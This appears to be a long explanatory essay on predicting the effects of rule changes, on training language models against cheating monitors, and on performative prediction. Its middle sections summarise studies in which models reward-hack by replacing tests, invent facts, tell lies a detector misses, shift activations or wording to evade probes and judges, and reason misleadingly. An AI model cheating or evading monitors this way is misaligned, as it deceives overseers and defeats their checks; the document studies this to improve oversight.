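Many changes of rule are small or familiar. Heckman notes that if a government has used a rule before, and can adjust for other differences between then and now, it can predict the rule's effect from what happened last time. Todd and Wolpin (2023) likewise tie the need for invariant structure to predicting the effects of programmes that nobody has tried. A company that has moved its threshold on a score between 0.7 and 0.9 several times can probably predict the result of moving it to 0.8, but it should be less confident about what will happen when it first uses that score as a training penalty. Lucas thought his argument was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting.

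The evidence that the critique explains why real economic models failed is also weaker than its fame suggests. Heckman considers the evidence that changes in government policy altered the equations of fitted models mixed at best, whereas the supply shocks of the 1970s definitely disturbed those equations. An overseer whose predictor has stopped working should therefore not assume that a model or its users have adapted, since the cases may have changed for some other reason.

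Researchers can test for invariance when rules have changed in the past. In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined an input as "super-exogenous" if researchers can estimate its relation to the outcome without modelling where the input comes from, and if that relation stays the same when the process generating the input changes. To test the second condition, researchers find the dates on which that process changed and check whether the relation changed with it. An overseer could do the same with past changes to a monitor or a training penalty, using random checks of unflagged cases from before and after each change.

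Such a test can easily miss a change that matters. If the rate of cheating among unflagged tasks doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%, the developer would have to check about 1,000 of them before the rule change and 1,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A pass also applies only to the kind of rule change that has already happened. The invented country's records from its years of 2% inflation contain no rule change, so they could not have been used for any such test.

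Some economists responded to Lucas by building models from people's preferences and the available technology, but Heckman wrote in 1999 that economic data had "not yielded many stable structural parameters" and that many economists did not find the estimates credible. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, also accepts an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas proposed with Thomas Sargent is open to the same critique, because people who form sensible expectations should expect that a government that has changed its rule once may change it again.

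Testing can still separate better structural models from worse ones. A 1986 study by LaLonde persuaded many economists that such models could not reproduce the results of a job training experiment. According to Heckman's 2010 paper, Heckman and Hotz later discarded the models that failed to fit data from before the programme, and the remaining models produced estimates close to the experiment's.

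Overseers have no established theory of why AI systems misbehave on which to base a structural model, but Marschak's Maxim suggests that they may not need such a model. To decide whether to keep a training penalty, the developer in the coding example needs to know how much the penalty changes the total amount of cheating. It can estimate this by training one copy of the model with the penalty and one without, then checking random samples of both copies' work, flagged or not. The estimate would apply only to that penalty and model, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison for a much stronger penalty or a new generation of models.

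## What happens when models are trained against monitors

Several research groups have compared models trained with and without penalties from monitors that look for cheating. In an early study at OpenAI, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. The study showed that a penalty can hide cheating instead of stopping it. Researchers have since run experiments to find out what makes each result more likely.

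### Three tasks with loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on three tasks, each with a loophole that rewards cheating.

| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Passing the tests | The model can replace the tests with its own |
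| Medical questions | Agreeing with a physician's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong guess earns half as much |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, detail and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

The researchers did not prompt the model to cheat or give it examples of cheating. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs ended in cheating, usually with more answers exploiting the loophole than correct ones.

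They then added monitors. One was a probe like the one Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, trained on examples of deception unrelated to coding. The other was a judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described cheating in general terms but didn't mention the loophole. On coding answers collected before these runs, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. A flagged answer lost 3 points, the most it could earn by passing the tests.

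Most runs still ended in cheating. When the researchers closed the loophole and tested the final models, those trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

Models trained against the probe evaded it in two stages. They first wrote more of the cheating answers that the probe already missed. Once cheating was common, their activations also shifted, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The researchers could distinguish the two effects by running the probe on both the original model's activations and the trained model's. Models trained against the judge produced more answers with surface features that tended to mislead it.

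### Why random errors are less harmful

The monitors made mistakes before training began, so Wong and colleagues tested whether they were not accurate enough. They built artificial monitors for the coding task, where they knew which answers cheated, by randomly flipping some of the true labels to leave 90%, 70% or 50% correct. The 90% and 70% monitors were at least as good at suppressing cheating and improving performance as real monitors of equal or higher measured accuracy.

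Part of the explanation is what cheating pays on average. Let a be the artificial monitor's accuracy and s the share of problems the model can solve honestly. Working code earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns 3, so the expected rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a).

When cheating began to spread, the model could solve about 35% of the problems. At that solve rate, with a monitor that is 90% accurate, cheating earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt earns about 1.25, so training favours honesty. The two earn the same when a = 1 − s/2, where a is the monitor's accuracy and s is the share of problems the model can solve. Here that accuracy is 82.5%.

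If the judge's errors are random, the model can learn nothing beyond these averages. A cheating answer that escapes once still has a 90% chance of being caught the next time, so no way of cheating is better than any other. A real judge's errors depend on the answer. Suppose it also catches 90% of cheating, but the answers it misses all share some feature. Cheating still earns 0.8 on average at first, but a cheating answer with that feature earns the full 3.5. Once such an answer appears, the training algorithm, GRPO, makes similar answers more likely, and the judge may end up missing nearly all the cheating.

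Accuracy combines two kinds of error, which complicates the comparison with real monitors. An artificial monitor with 90% accuracy catches 90% of cheating, while the real judge caught only 67%, and much of its accuracy came from rarely flagging honest answers. The same formulas give the rewards before any evasion if we use each monitor's own error rates.

| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest answers flagged | Reward for cheating | Reward for an honest attempt |
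|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Real judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

Even with random errors, the real judge would have discouraged cheating less than the 90% monitor, so the 70% monitor is the more informative comparison. It catches about as much cheating as the judge but flags far more honest answers, so on these figures the judge should have worked better. It did not, which suggests that the judge lost this advantage because its errors followed a pattern.

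### Judges that looked alike before training

Wong and colleagues also compared judges. Before training, Qwen3 235B and another large model, GLM 5.1, had accuracies of 85.7% and 85.2% on the coding benchmark, and each caught about 67% of cheating. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the researchers tested only four. Letting the judge reason before giving a score helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

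A second judge may not catch what the first one misses. Qwen3 235B's accuracy as a judge fell by 43% in three of the runs against it. The accuracy of the other three judges, which had played no part in those runs, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. With only three runs, these estimates are rough (the 95% interval for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%), but they suggest that the judges shared weaknesses. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators and the models they grade often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

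A monitor can also lose its ability to detect cheating in a run where no cheating occurs. In one coding run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The model never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm. Training nearly eliminated the false alarms, partly by shifting the model's activations. A developer who watched only this run would have seen the probe's accuracy rise from about 50% to nearly 100%. But the probe went from catching 89% of a stored set of cheating answers to catching 48%.

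### How strongly to penalise

Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's influence as the average size of its penalties divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 training steps. Weak or infrequent penalties had no effect on cheating. Cheating still earned enough reward despite the occasional penalty, so the models could keep cheating without evading the monitor.

Stronger penalties reduced cheating but increased the incentive to evade the monitor. Across the experiments, a monitor's influence had a correlation of −0.65 with the share of runs that ended in cheating or collapse, and a weaker correlation of 0.24 with how far activations shifted away from what the probe detects. In the harshest setting, the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing the tests. In that setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers that drew little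 or no penalty.

Developers can instead use a monitor to screen answers, dropping flagged ones from training without penalising them. Screening with the probe prevented the shift in activations, because answers gained nothing from a lower probe score. The models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge did not help.

Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels marked an answer as cheating only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so replacing tests became more common. Screening keeps detected cheating from earning reward, but it does not teach the model that cheating is worse than an honest attempt.

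Making the training problems easier helped even without a monitor. Only six of the ten unmonitored runs ended in cheating, and doubling the length of training hardly changed this. Easier problems also lower the accuracy a monitor needs, because they raise s, the share of problems the model can solve honestly. At s = 0.5, a monitor would need 75% accuracy rather than 82.5%.

### Redesigned monitors for medicine and biography

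The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones. They also used the probes for screening instead of penalties and switched to a more capable judge.

| Task and monitor | Original design | Redesigned: change in the cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
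| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

On the medical questions, both redesigned monitors reduced cheating to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did not lower performance, while the probe lowered it by 1.2 points.

The medical probe, with an AUC of only 0.65, shows how little accuracy can matter. Lowering its threshold raised the share of cheating it caught from 18% to 75% and the share of honest answers it flagged from 10% to 48%, while its accuracy went from 62% to 61%. A developer who chose the threshold by accuracy would have kept the original one, which was part of a design that had no effect. The improved design also included other changes, and each change contributed to the improvement.

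The biography probe remained weak, catching 68% of the invented biographies in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. The judge did much better, though it did not match training without the loophole. Models trained with the judge could support 32% of their factual claims, compared with 11% for models trained without a monitor and 49% for models trained without the loophole.

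These results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, and larger models may find more sophisticated ways to evade monitors. The researchers also knew every loophole in advance and could label every answer. A developer who knew of a loophole would normally close it. Monitors are most useful for loopholes nobody has noticed, where a developer would have no labels for choosing thresholds. Wong and colleagues say that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training tasks.

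### When lie detectors produce honesty

Cundy and Gleave found conditions under which training with a monitor usually works. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts information given to the model. An expensive rater checks any answer that a lie detector flags, while cheap raters judge the rest and prefer the lies. The detector uses the model's activations, and the researchers train it on 5% of the data.

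An undetected lie scores 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores determine which answers the simulated raters prefer, and a reward model trained on their choices then guides GRPO. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie scores 2 − 3t on average, so lying should score higher than answering truthfully only if the detector catches less than a third of lies.

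In the experiments, the detector had to be much better than that. Models trained with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies were deceptive more than 85% of the time, while a model trained with one that caught 95% lied only 8% of the time. With a detector that caught 57%, an average lie was worth 0.29 points, far less than the truth, but the trained model lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, so the model had learned to tell the kind of lies that the detector missed. This is further evidence that patterns in a monitor's errors matter as much as their number.

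Exploration during training also affected how often models lied. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't try out its own answers and learn which ones escape detection. Models trained this way with realistic detectors lied less than 25% of the time. The drawback of DPO is that methods that explore usually train better models.

The third factor was the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew. When the penalty's weight was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave's default weight was 0.1. Wong and colleagues used 0.001, which may be one reason their models evaded monitors so readily. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong penalty, because recent training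 methods use weaker and weaker ones.

The detector was also harder to evade than a probe in ordinary training. It always used the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its words.

### Misleading reasoning without a monitor

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by monitoring a model's written reasoning and never using that reasoning in training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this might work because training then rewards reasoning only for leading to a good final answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the answer is penalised for showing, such as an intention to misbehave.

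In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) show that a model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even when training does not directly reward or penalise that reasoning. They trained three language models, without a monitor, on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt asked for an answer under a word limit, but only answers over the limit earned a reward. In another, the model compared two answers that people liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini.

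The trained models followed the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read the question and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the cheating. In the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mostly about how to stay within it. Yan and Hewitt think models reason about what the prompt asks for, while the reward changes what they do.

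This experiment shows that innocent reasoning is weak evidence of innocent behaviour when the reward may be faulty, as rewards for complex tasks often are. A monitor that also read the answers could have caught the cheating by counting the words.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They showed a language model answers from training with their rewards, and had it describe what the reward seemed to favour. When they added this description to the training prompts, the models began to mention the real reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure. These rewards were simple enough to describe in a sentence or two. A reward that is faulty only in rare cases may be much harder to describe.

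Rewarding the reasoning directly does not always make it less informative. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) propose that it does so when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the answer. When they penalized length in a task that required tracking coin flips, the model began using abbreviations that readers could not interpret. Baker and colleagues' penalty seems to fit this account, because it discouraged plans to cheat while cheating itself was still rewarded.

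### Whether to train on a monitor at all

Some researchers think developers should never train against a misalignment detector. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating Against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different to Training Against One*, argues this with a hypothetical example. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to any misaligned model would let it pass.

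If the developer penalises models for failing the test, MacDermott expects training to make that small change. A model that passes would then still have only a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, since

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Discarding models works because, as in the earlier example of choosing among finished models, rejecting some does not change the others. But only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would have to pay for between five and six full training runs on average.

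One reader objected that training methods may succeed or fail together. If there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do, a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one either way, so the chance that it is aligned is still 10%. The only warning would be the number of models that failed first.

MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% figure for training against the test is an assumption. Cundy and Gleave's best detectors and Wong and colleagues' redesigned judges did much better than that figure implies, so training on a monitor does not always fail. A reply to MacDermott, *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment. Developers therefore have to decide which measures to use in training and which to hold back.

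Nanda (2026), one of Wong's co-authors, argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine whether measures based on a model's internal activations are more dangerous than measures based on its answers. Nanda worries less about a probe that stays fixed during training than about one that developers keep retraining, because developers can probably train a new probe that works after using a fixed one, while repeated retraining may produce a model on which no probe works. Wong and colleagues' results give this some support, because the activations shifted mainly at the layer the probe used and at a nearby one. But they did not test whether a new probe would work.

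The main objection to Nanda's position is that, to tell whether misbehaviour has stopped or only become hidden, developers need some measurements that are kept out of training. *When Should We Train Against a Scheming Monitor?* says that leaving known misbehaviour in a model may be unsafe, but training against the monitor may select for deception that is harder to detect.

The experiments suggest that whether to penalise a model for what a monitor detects depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Where developers can check the result independently, for example by running code against hidden tests, they can try a penalty and drop it if cheating continues. For a hidden intention to deceive, the monitor may be the only evidence they have, and none of these experiments shows that a penalty would be safe. In that case, rejecting the model or investigating the cause seems wiser, even if that means another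 training run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train a model's written reasoning to "look nice".

A developer can also train on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller one had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that this gives outsiders less reason to trust these models' reasoning as evidence of what they intend. It doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, and notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little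 on evidence from the models' reasoning.

Inspecting 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward function would almost certainly have exposed an error that affected 8% of episodes. The rarer error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For errors that rare, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in stored episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

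## Predictions that change what they predict

When a predictor stops working because people or models have reacted to it, developers usually collect new data and retrain it. The retrained predictor may then cause another reaction, and they have to retrain again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a theory of when this process settles down and how good the result is. (Its first author also led the Wisconsin schools study.)

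Economists had asked a similar question about forecasts, as recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. Suppose a candidate forecast to win a share p of the vote actually wins 0.3 + 0.4p. A forecast of 40% would lead to a result of 46%, but a forecast of 50% would come true.

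### Stable predictors and optimal ones

Let θ stand for a predictor's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases, including their outcomes, that the developer would see after deploying the predictor with those parameters. If ℓ(z; θ) is the predictor's loss on a case z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)].

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the cases. A predictor is performatively optimal if no other has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other has a lower loss on the data that it has itself produced:

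θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)}[ℓ(z; θ)].

Repeated retraining means choosing each new predictor to fit the data produced by the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)}[ℓ(z; θ)].

If this process settles, the result is a stable predictor. A developer can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the predictor changes. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the developer can't tell from current data how well other predictors would do once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

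### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and the probability that the outcome Y is 1 equals

1/2 + μX + εθX.

The predictor forecasts 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. Here μ is the feature's own influence on the outcome, and ε is the forecast's influence on it. Let both be 0.2.

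With no predictor in use, Y is 1 in 70% of cases with X = +1 and in 30% of the others. A developer who trains on these data gets θ = 0.20. Deploying that predictor moves the rates to 74% and 26%, so retraining gives 0.24, and the next round gives 0.248. The values approach 0.25, where the predictor forecasts 75% and 75% is what happens. But the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

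which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333, rather than at the stable value of μ/(1 − ε).

| | Static solution | Stable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast when X = +1 | 70% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual rate when X = +1 | 74% | 75% | 76.7% |
| Loss after deployment | 0.194 | 0.1875 | 0.183 |

The optimal predictor is poorly calibrated, since it forecasts 83.3% where the rate is 76.7%. It still has the lowest loss because its extreme forecasts push the outcome's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

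Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two influences on the loss. If the current data come from a predictor φ, the performative risk of a new predictor θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from D. They call reducing the first term learning and reducing the second steering. A developer who replaces the stable coin predictor with the optimal one does worse at learning, because the loss on existing data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Steering then lowers it by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

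Steering can hurt the people whose outcomes the predictor forecasts. Suppose Y = 1 means a user comes to harm, and 80% of users have X = +1. Without a predictor, 62% of users are harmed. The share is 64.4% with the static solution, 65% with the stable predictor and 66% with the optimal one. A developer who chose among the three by accuracy after deployment would pick the one that does the most harm. If Y = 1 meant a user recovered from an illness, the same choice would do the most good, and the losses would be identical. So neither stability nor a low loss is evidence that a predictor is good for the people it affects.

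### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

εβ/γ < 1.

In this condition, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance that cases would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the parameters change by one unit. The loss's minimum curvature is γ. When the curvature is higher, the lowest point of the loss moves less for a given change in the data.

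Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, ε is 0.2 and both β and γ are 2, so the ratio is 0.2 and the distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Three rounds reduce it by a factor of at least 100. With a ratio of 0.9, the same reduction could take 44 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues show that all three requirements matter by giving examples in which retraining never settles because the reaction is too strong, the loss isn't smooth, or its curvature can be zero. In their own test, they simulated a lender with real credit records but assumed the formula for how applicants respond. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the curvature requirement, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the predictors used to oversee AI, but it helps identify what makes a feedback loop unstable.

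### Distribution maps in AI oversight

To apply the framework to an overseer's predictor, we have to say who or what reacts to it.

| Predictor | What reacts | What D(θ) describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The policy trained on its scores | That policy's answers and raters' choices between them |
| Risk classifier | Users, who may reword requests, leave or give up | The requests sent while the classifier is in force, and any harm that follows |
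| Public benchmark | Developers who train models to do well on it | The models they submit, and how useful those models are |

For a reward model, the sensitivity depends partly on the weight λ on the KL penalty. With λ = 0.05, as in the earlier example, a rise of 0.1 in one answer's score multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing it by about 7.4. With λ = 0.2, the factor is only about 1.6. A weaker penalty makes the policy's answers, and the next round of preference data, more sensitive to small changes in the reward model.

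For risk classifiers, Perdomo and colleagues borrow a model of people who change their features to get a better score. If each person wants a low score and the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change, then someone with features x will present

x′ = x − εθ,

where a larger ε means that changing features is cheaper. Doubling the weight on a feature doubles how far people shift it. Their true intentions stay the same, so a classifier that relies heavily on wording would mostly teach attackers to use different words.

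A benchmark acts as a predictor when people use its total score to forecast how useful a model will be. Its parameters are the weights on its tasks. If its organisers increase the weight on coding, developers have a reason to train more on coding problems like those in the benchmark, and a high score may become weaker evidence that a model is useful on other tasks.

This resembles Goodhart's law, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that the data can change without anyone manipulating a measure. Drivers who follow an app's advice to take an empty road will fill it without trying to fool the app.

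Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that in the basic framework, the world reacts to each predictor as if it were the first. This assumption is reasonable for reward models if the developer trains every new policy from the same starting point, but not if the developer keeps training the previous policy. It is doubtful for risk classifiers, because users who have learned to get around a classifier will remember how when the company brings it back.

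### Why thresholds cause jumps

A finite sensitivity means that a small change in the predictor can cause only a small change in the data. Decision rules with thresholds can violate this condition. If a company bans accounts that score above 0.8, a change in the predictor that raises an account's score from 0.799 to 0.801 takes its owner from full access to none. When scores are spread out, such a change affects few people, and the overall data may still shift smoothly. When thousands of accounts run the same script and have the same score, the change can push them all over the threshold at once and cause a large shift in the data.

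Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example, restated here as a security decision. A company forecasts the probability that attackers will exploit a certain kind of flaw, and patches the flaw if the forecast is at least 50%. Patches always work, and attackers exploit every unpatched flaw. If the company forecasts 0%, it doesn't patch, an attack follows, and retraining raises the forecast to 100%. The company then patches, no attack follows, and retraining returns the forecast to 0%. Because no forecast is stable, the forecasts alternate forever and are completely wrong every time.

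The forecast with the lowest squared error is 50%, with a loss of 0.25, while a forecast of 49% has a loss of 0.26. The two are almost equally accurate, but the 50% forecast prevents every attack and the 49% forecast prevents none. A forecast of 100% has the highest loss of any forecast that triggers a patch, yet it protects users just as well as 50%.

### Stable predictors that are as bad as possible

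Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal predictors are close together when the reaction is weak and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that this guarantee can be empty. In a case of their counterexample, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the data consist of a single number z = 0.8θ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2.

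Here εβ/γ is 0.8, so retraining converges. θ starts at 1, falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², so the loss after deployment rises from −0.3 to −0.19 to −0.12 and approaches 0, the highest possible loss. Each round improves the fit to the latest data but increases the loss after the next deployment. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the stable predictor's loss would be 30 units above the optimum.

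This happens in their example whenever εβ/γ is above one half. Below that, and under a further condition on how the data distributions combine, Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk has only one local minimum, so ordinary search methods can find the optimum. They propose estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the predictor with the lowest estimated performative risk, which requires the map to have a simple form. An overseer should also be wary of minimizing performative risk, because the method will steer people if steering lowers the loss.

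### When reactions are strong

Researchers have since studied what happens when εβ/γ is above 1. Their results are mostly theorems, and the tests described below used simulated loans and employment records rather than reward models or monitors.

Methods cleverer than retraining probably can't find a stable predictor quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ slightly exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable predictor is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that experts believe has no fast general solution. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by retraining on the data from one predictor after another needs exponentially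 many rounds. Both results concern the hardest cases, and a particular company's classifier may be much easier to stabilise.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using several predictors. For each case, the developer picks one at random from a fixed collection. This mixture is stable if no single predictor would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. The developer can build a stable mixture by deploying the successive predictors of any "no-regret" algorithm and then choosing among them with equal probability. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. The proof makes no assumption about how people react, so it holds even when reactions depend on thresholds.

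In the patching example, a suitable algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round. Starting from a forecast of 0%, the company would then forecast 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on, approaching 50%. Farina and Perdomo show that a mixture of these forecasts is stable and, in the limit, optimal. But every second forecast is just below the threshold, so attackers succeed about half the time. A company that always forecast 50% would have almost the same loss and suffer no attacks.

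Mixtures raise a question of fairness too, because two users who send the same request may be treated differently by chance. They can also take many deployments to build. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly

d × log(1/a),

where d is the number of parameters and a is how far from perfect stability the developer will accept. They prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when a is small. For a classifier with 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large platform might manage a few dozen a year, so this would take about two years. With a million parameters, the number would be about seven million.

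If εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the resulting mixture and deploy a single stable predictor. The method requires a convex loss, which means that the loss at the average of two sets of parameters is never higher than the average of their losses. A linear probe on a frozen language model can meet this requirement, but a reward model made by retraining a whole language model does not. Farina and Perdomo give an example of a non-convex loss for which every mixture is far from stable.

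### Signals that do not depend on the predictor

Retraining may do better than the worst cases suggest if part of the outcome never depends on the predictor. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose the average watch time is s + bf, where s reflects the video's quality, f is the prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. Hardt adds a penalty δf² to the squared error, which discourages large predictions. Each round of retraining then gives

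fₜ₊₁ = (s + bfₜ)/(1 + δ),

and the predictions converge to s/(1 + δ − b) if the size of b is less than 1 + δ.

With b = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions for a video with s = 1 keep growing, from 1 to 2.5 to 4.75 and so on. With a penalty of δ = 1, they settle at 2, and predictions for a video with s = 0.5 settle at 1. The platform ranks the two videos correctly, but people watch them for 4 and 2 units of time, so both predictions are half the true value. An overseer who used a similar method might get a good AUC but poor calibration.

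The ranking is also reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every case. If b were 0.5 for the better video and 1.5 for the worse one, their predictions would settle at 0.67 and 1, so the worse video would rank higher. The same could happen to a risk classifier if some groups of users react to it more strongly than others.

When the feedback is constant, the developer can work out its strength from three successive predictors. The coin predictor moved from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.248. The second step is a fifth of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.2, and the developer can calculate the stable value of 0.25 without further retraining. With real data, the steps might be too small to measure. If each value had a standard error of 0.01, the developer couldn't distinguish the second step of 0.008 from zero.

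Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models, and derives conditions under which the first model's influence fades. Of these results, this is the closest to language models, but it concerns their training rather than their oversight.

The data may also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the predictor, such as a new kind of attack. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the data at time t as

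Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where αₜ is the share of cases that don't react to the predictor and Pₜ is their distribution. These cases make retraining more stable. If εβ/γ is 1.25 but 40% of cases never react, the effective ratio is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, and retraining can keep up with a slowly moving target. If Pₜ changes quickly, however, each new predictor will be fitted to conditions that have already passed.

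### Changing the world while learning from it

Companies often try a predictor on some users before applying it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well the trial results carry over when both groups react to the predictor. They derive upper limits on the error, assuming that the loss is strongly convex and that the data shift smoothly. These limits grow with the share of people in the trial whose data change after the predictor is deployed, so a developer can conclude less about everyone else when the predictor changes more of the people it learns from.

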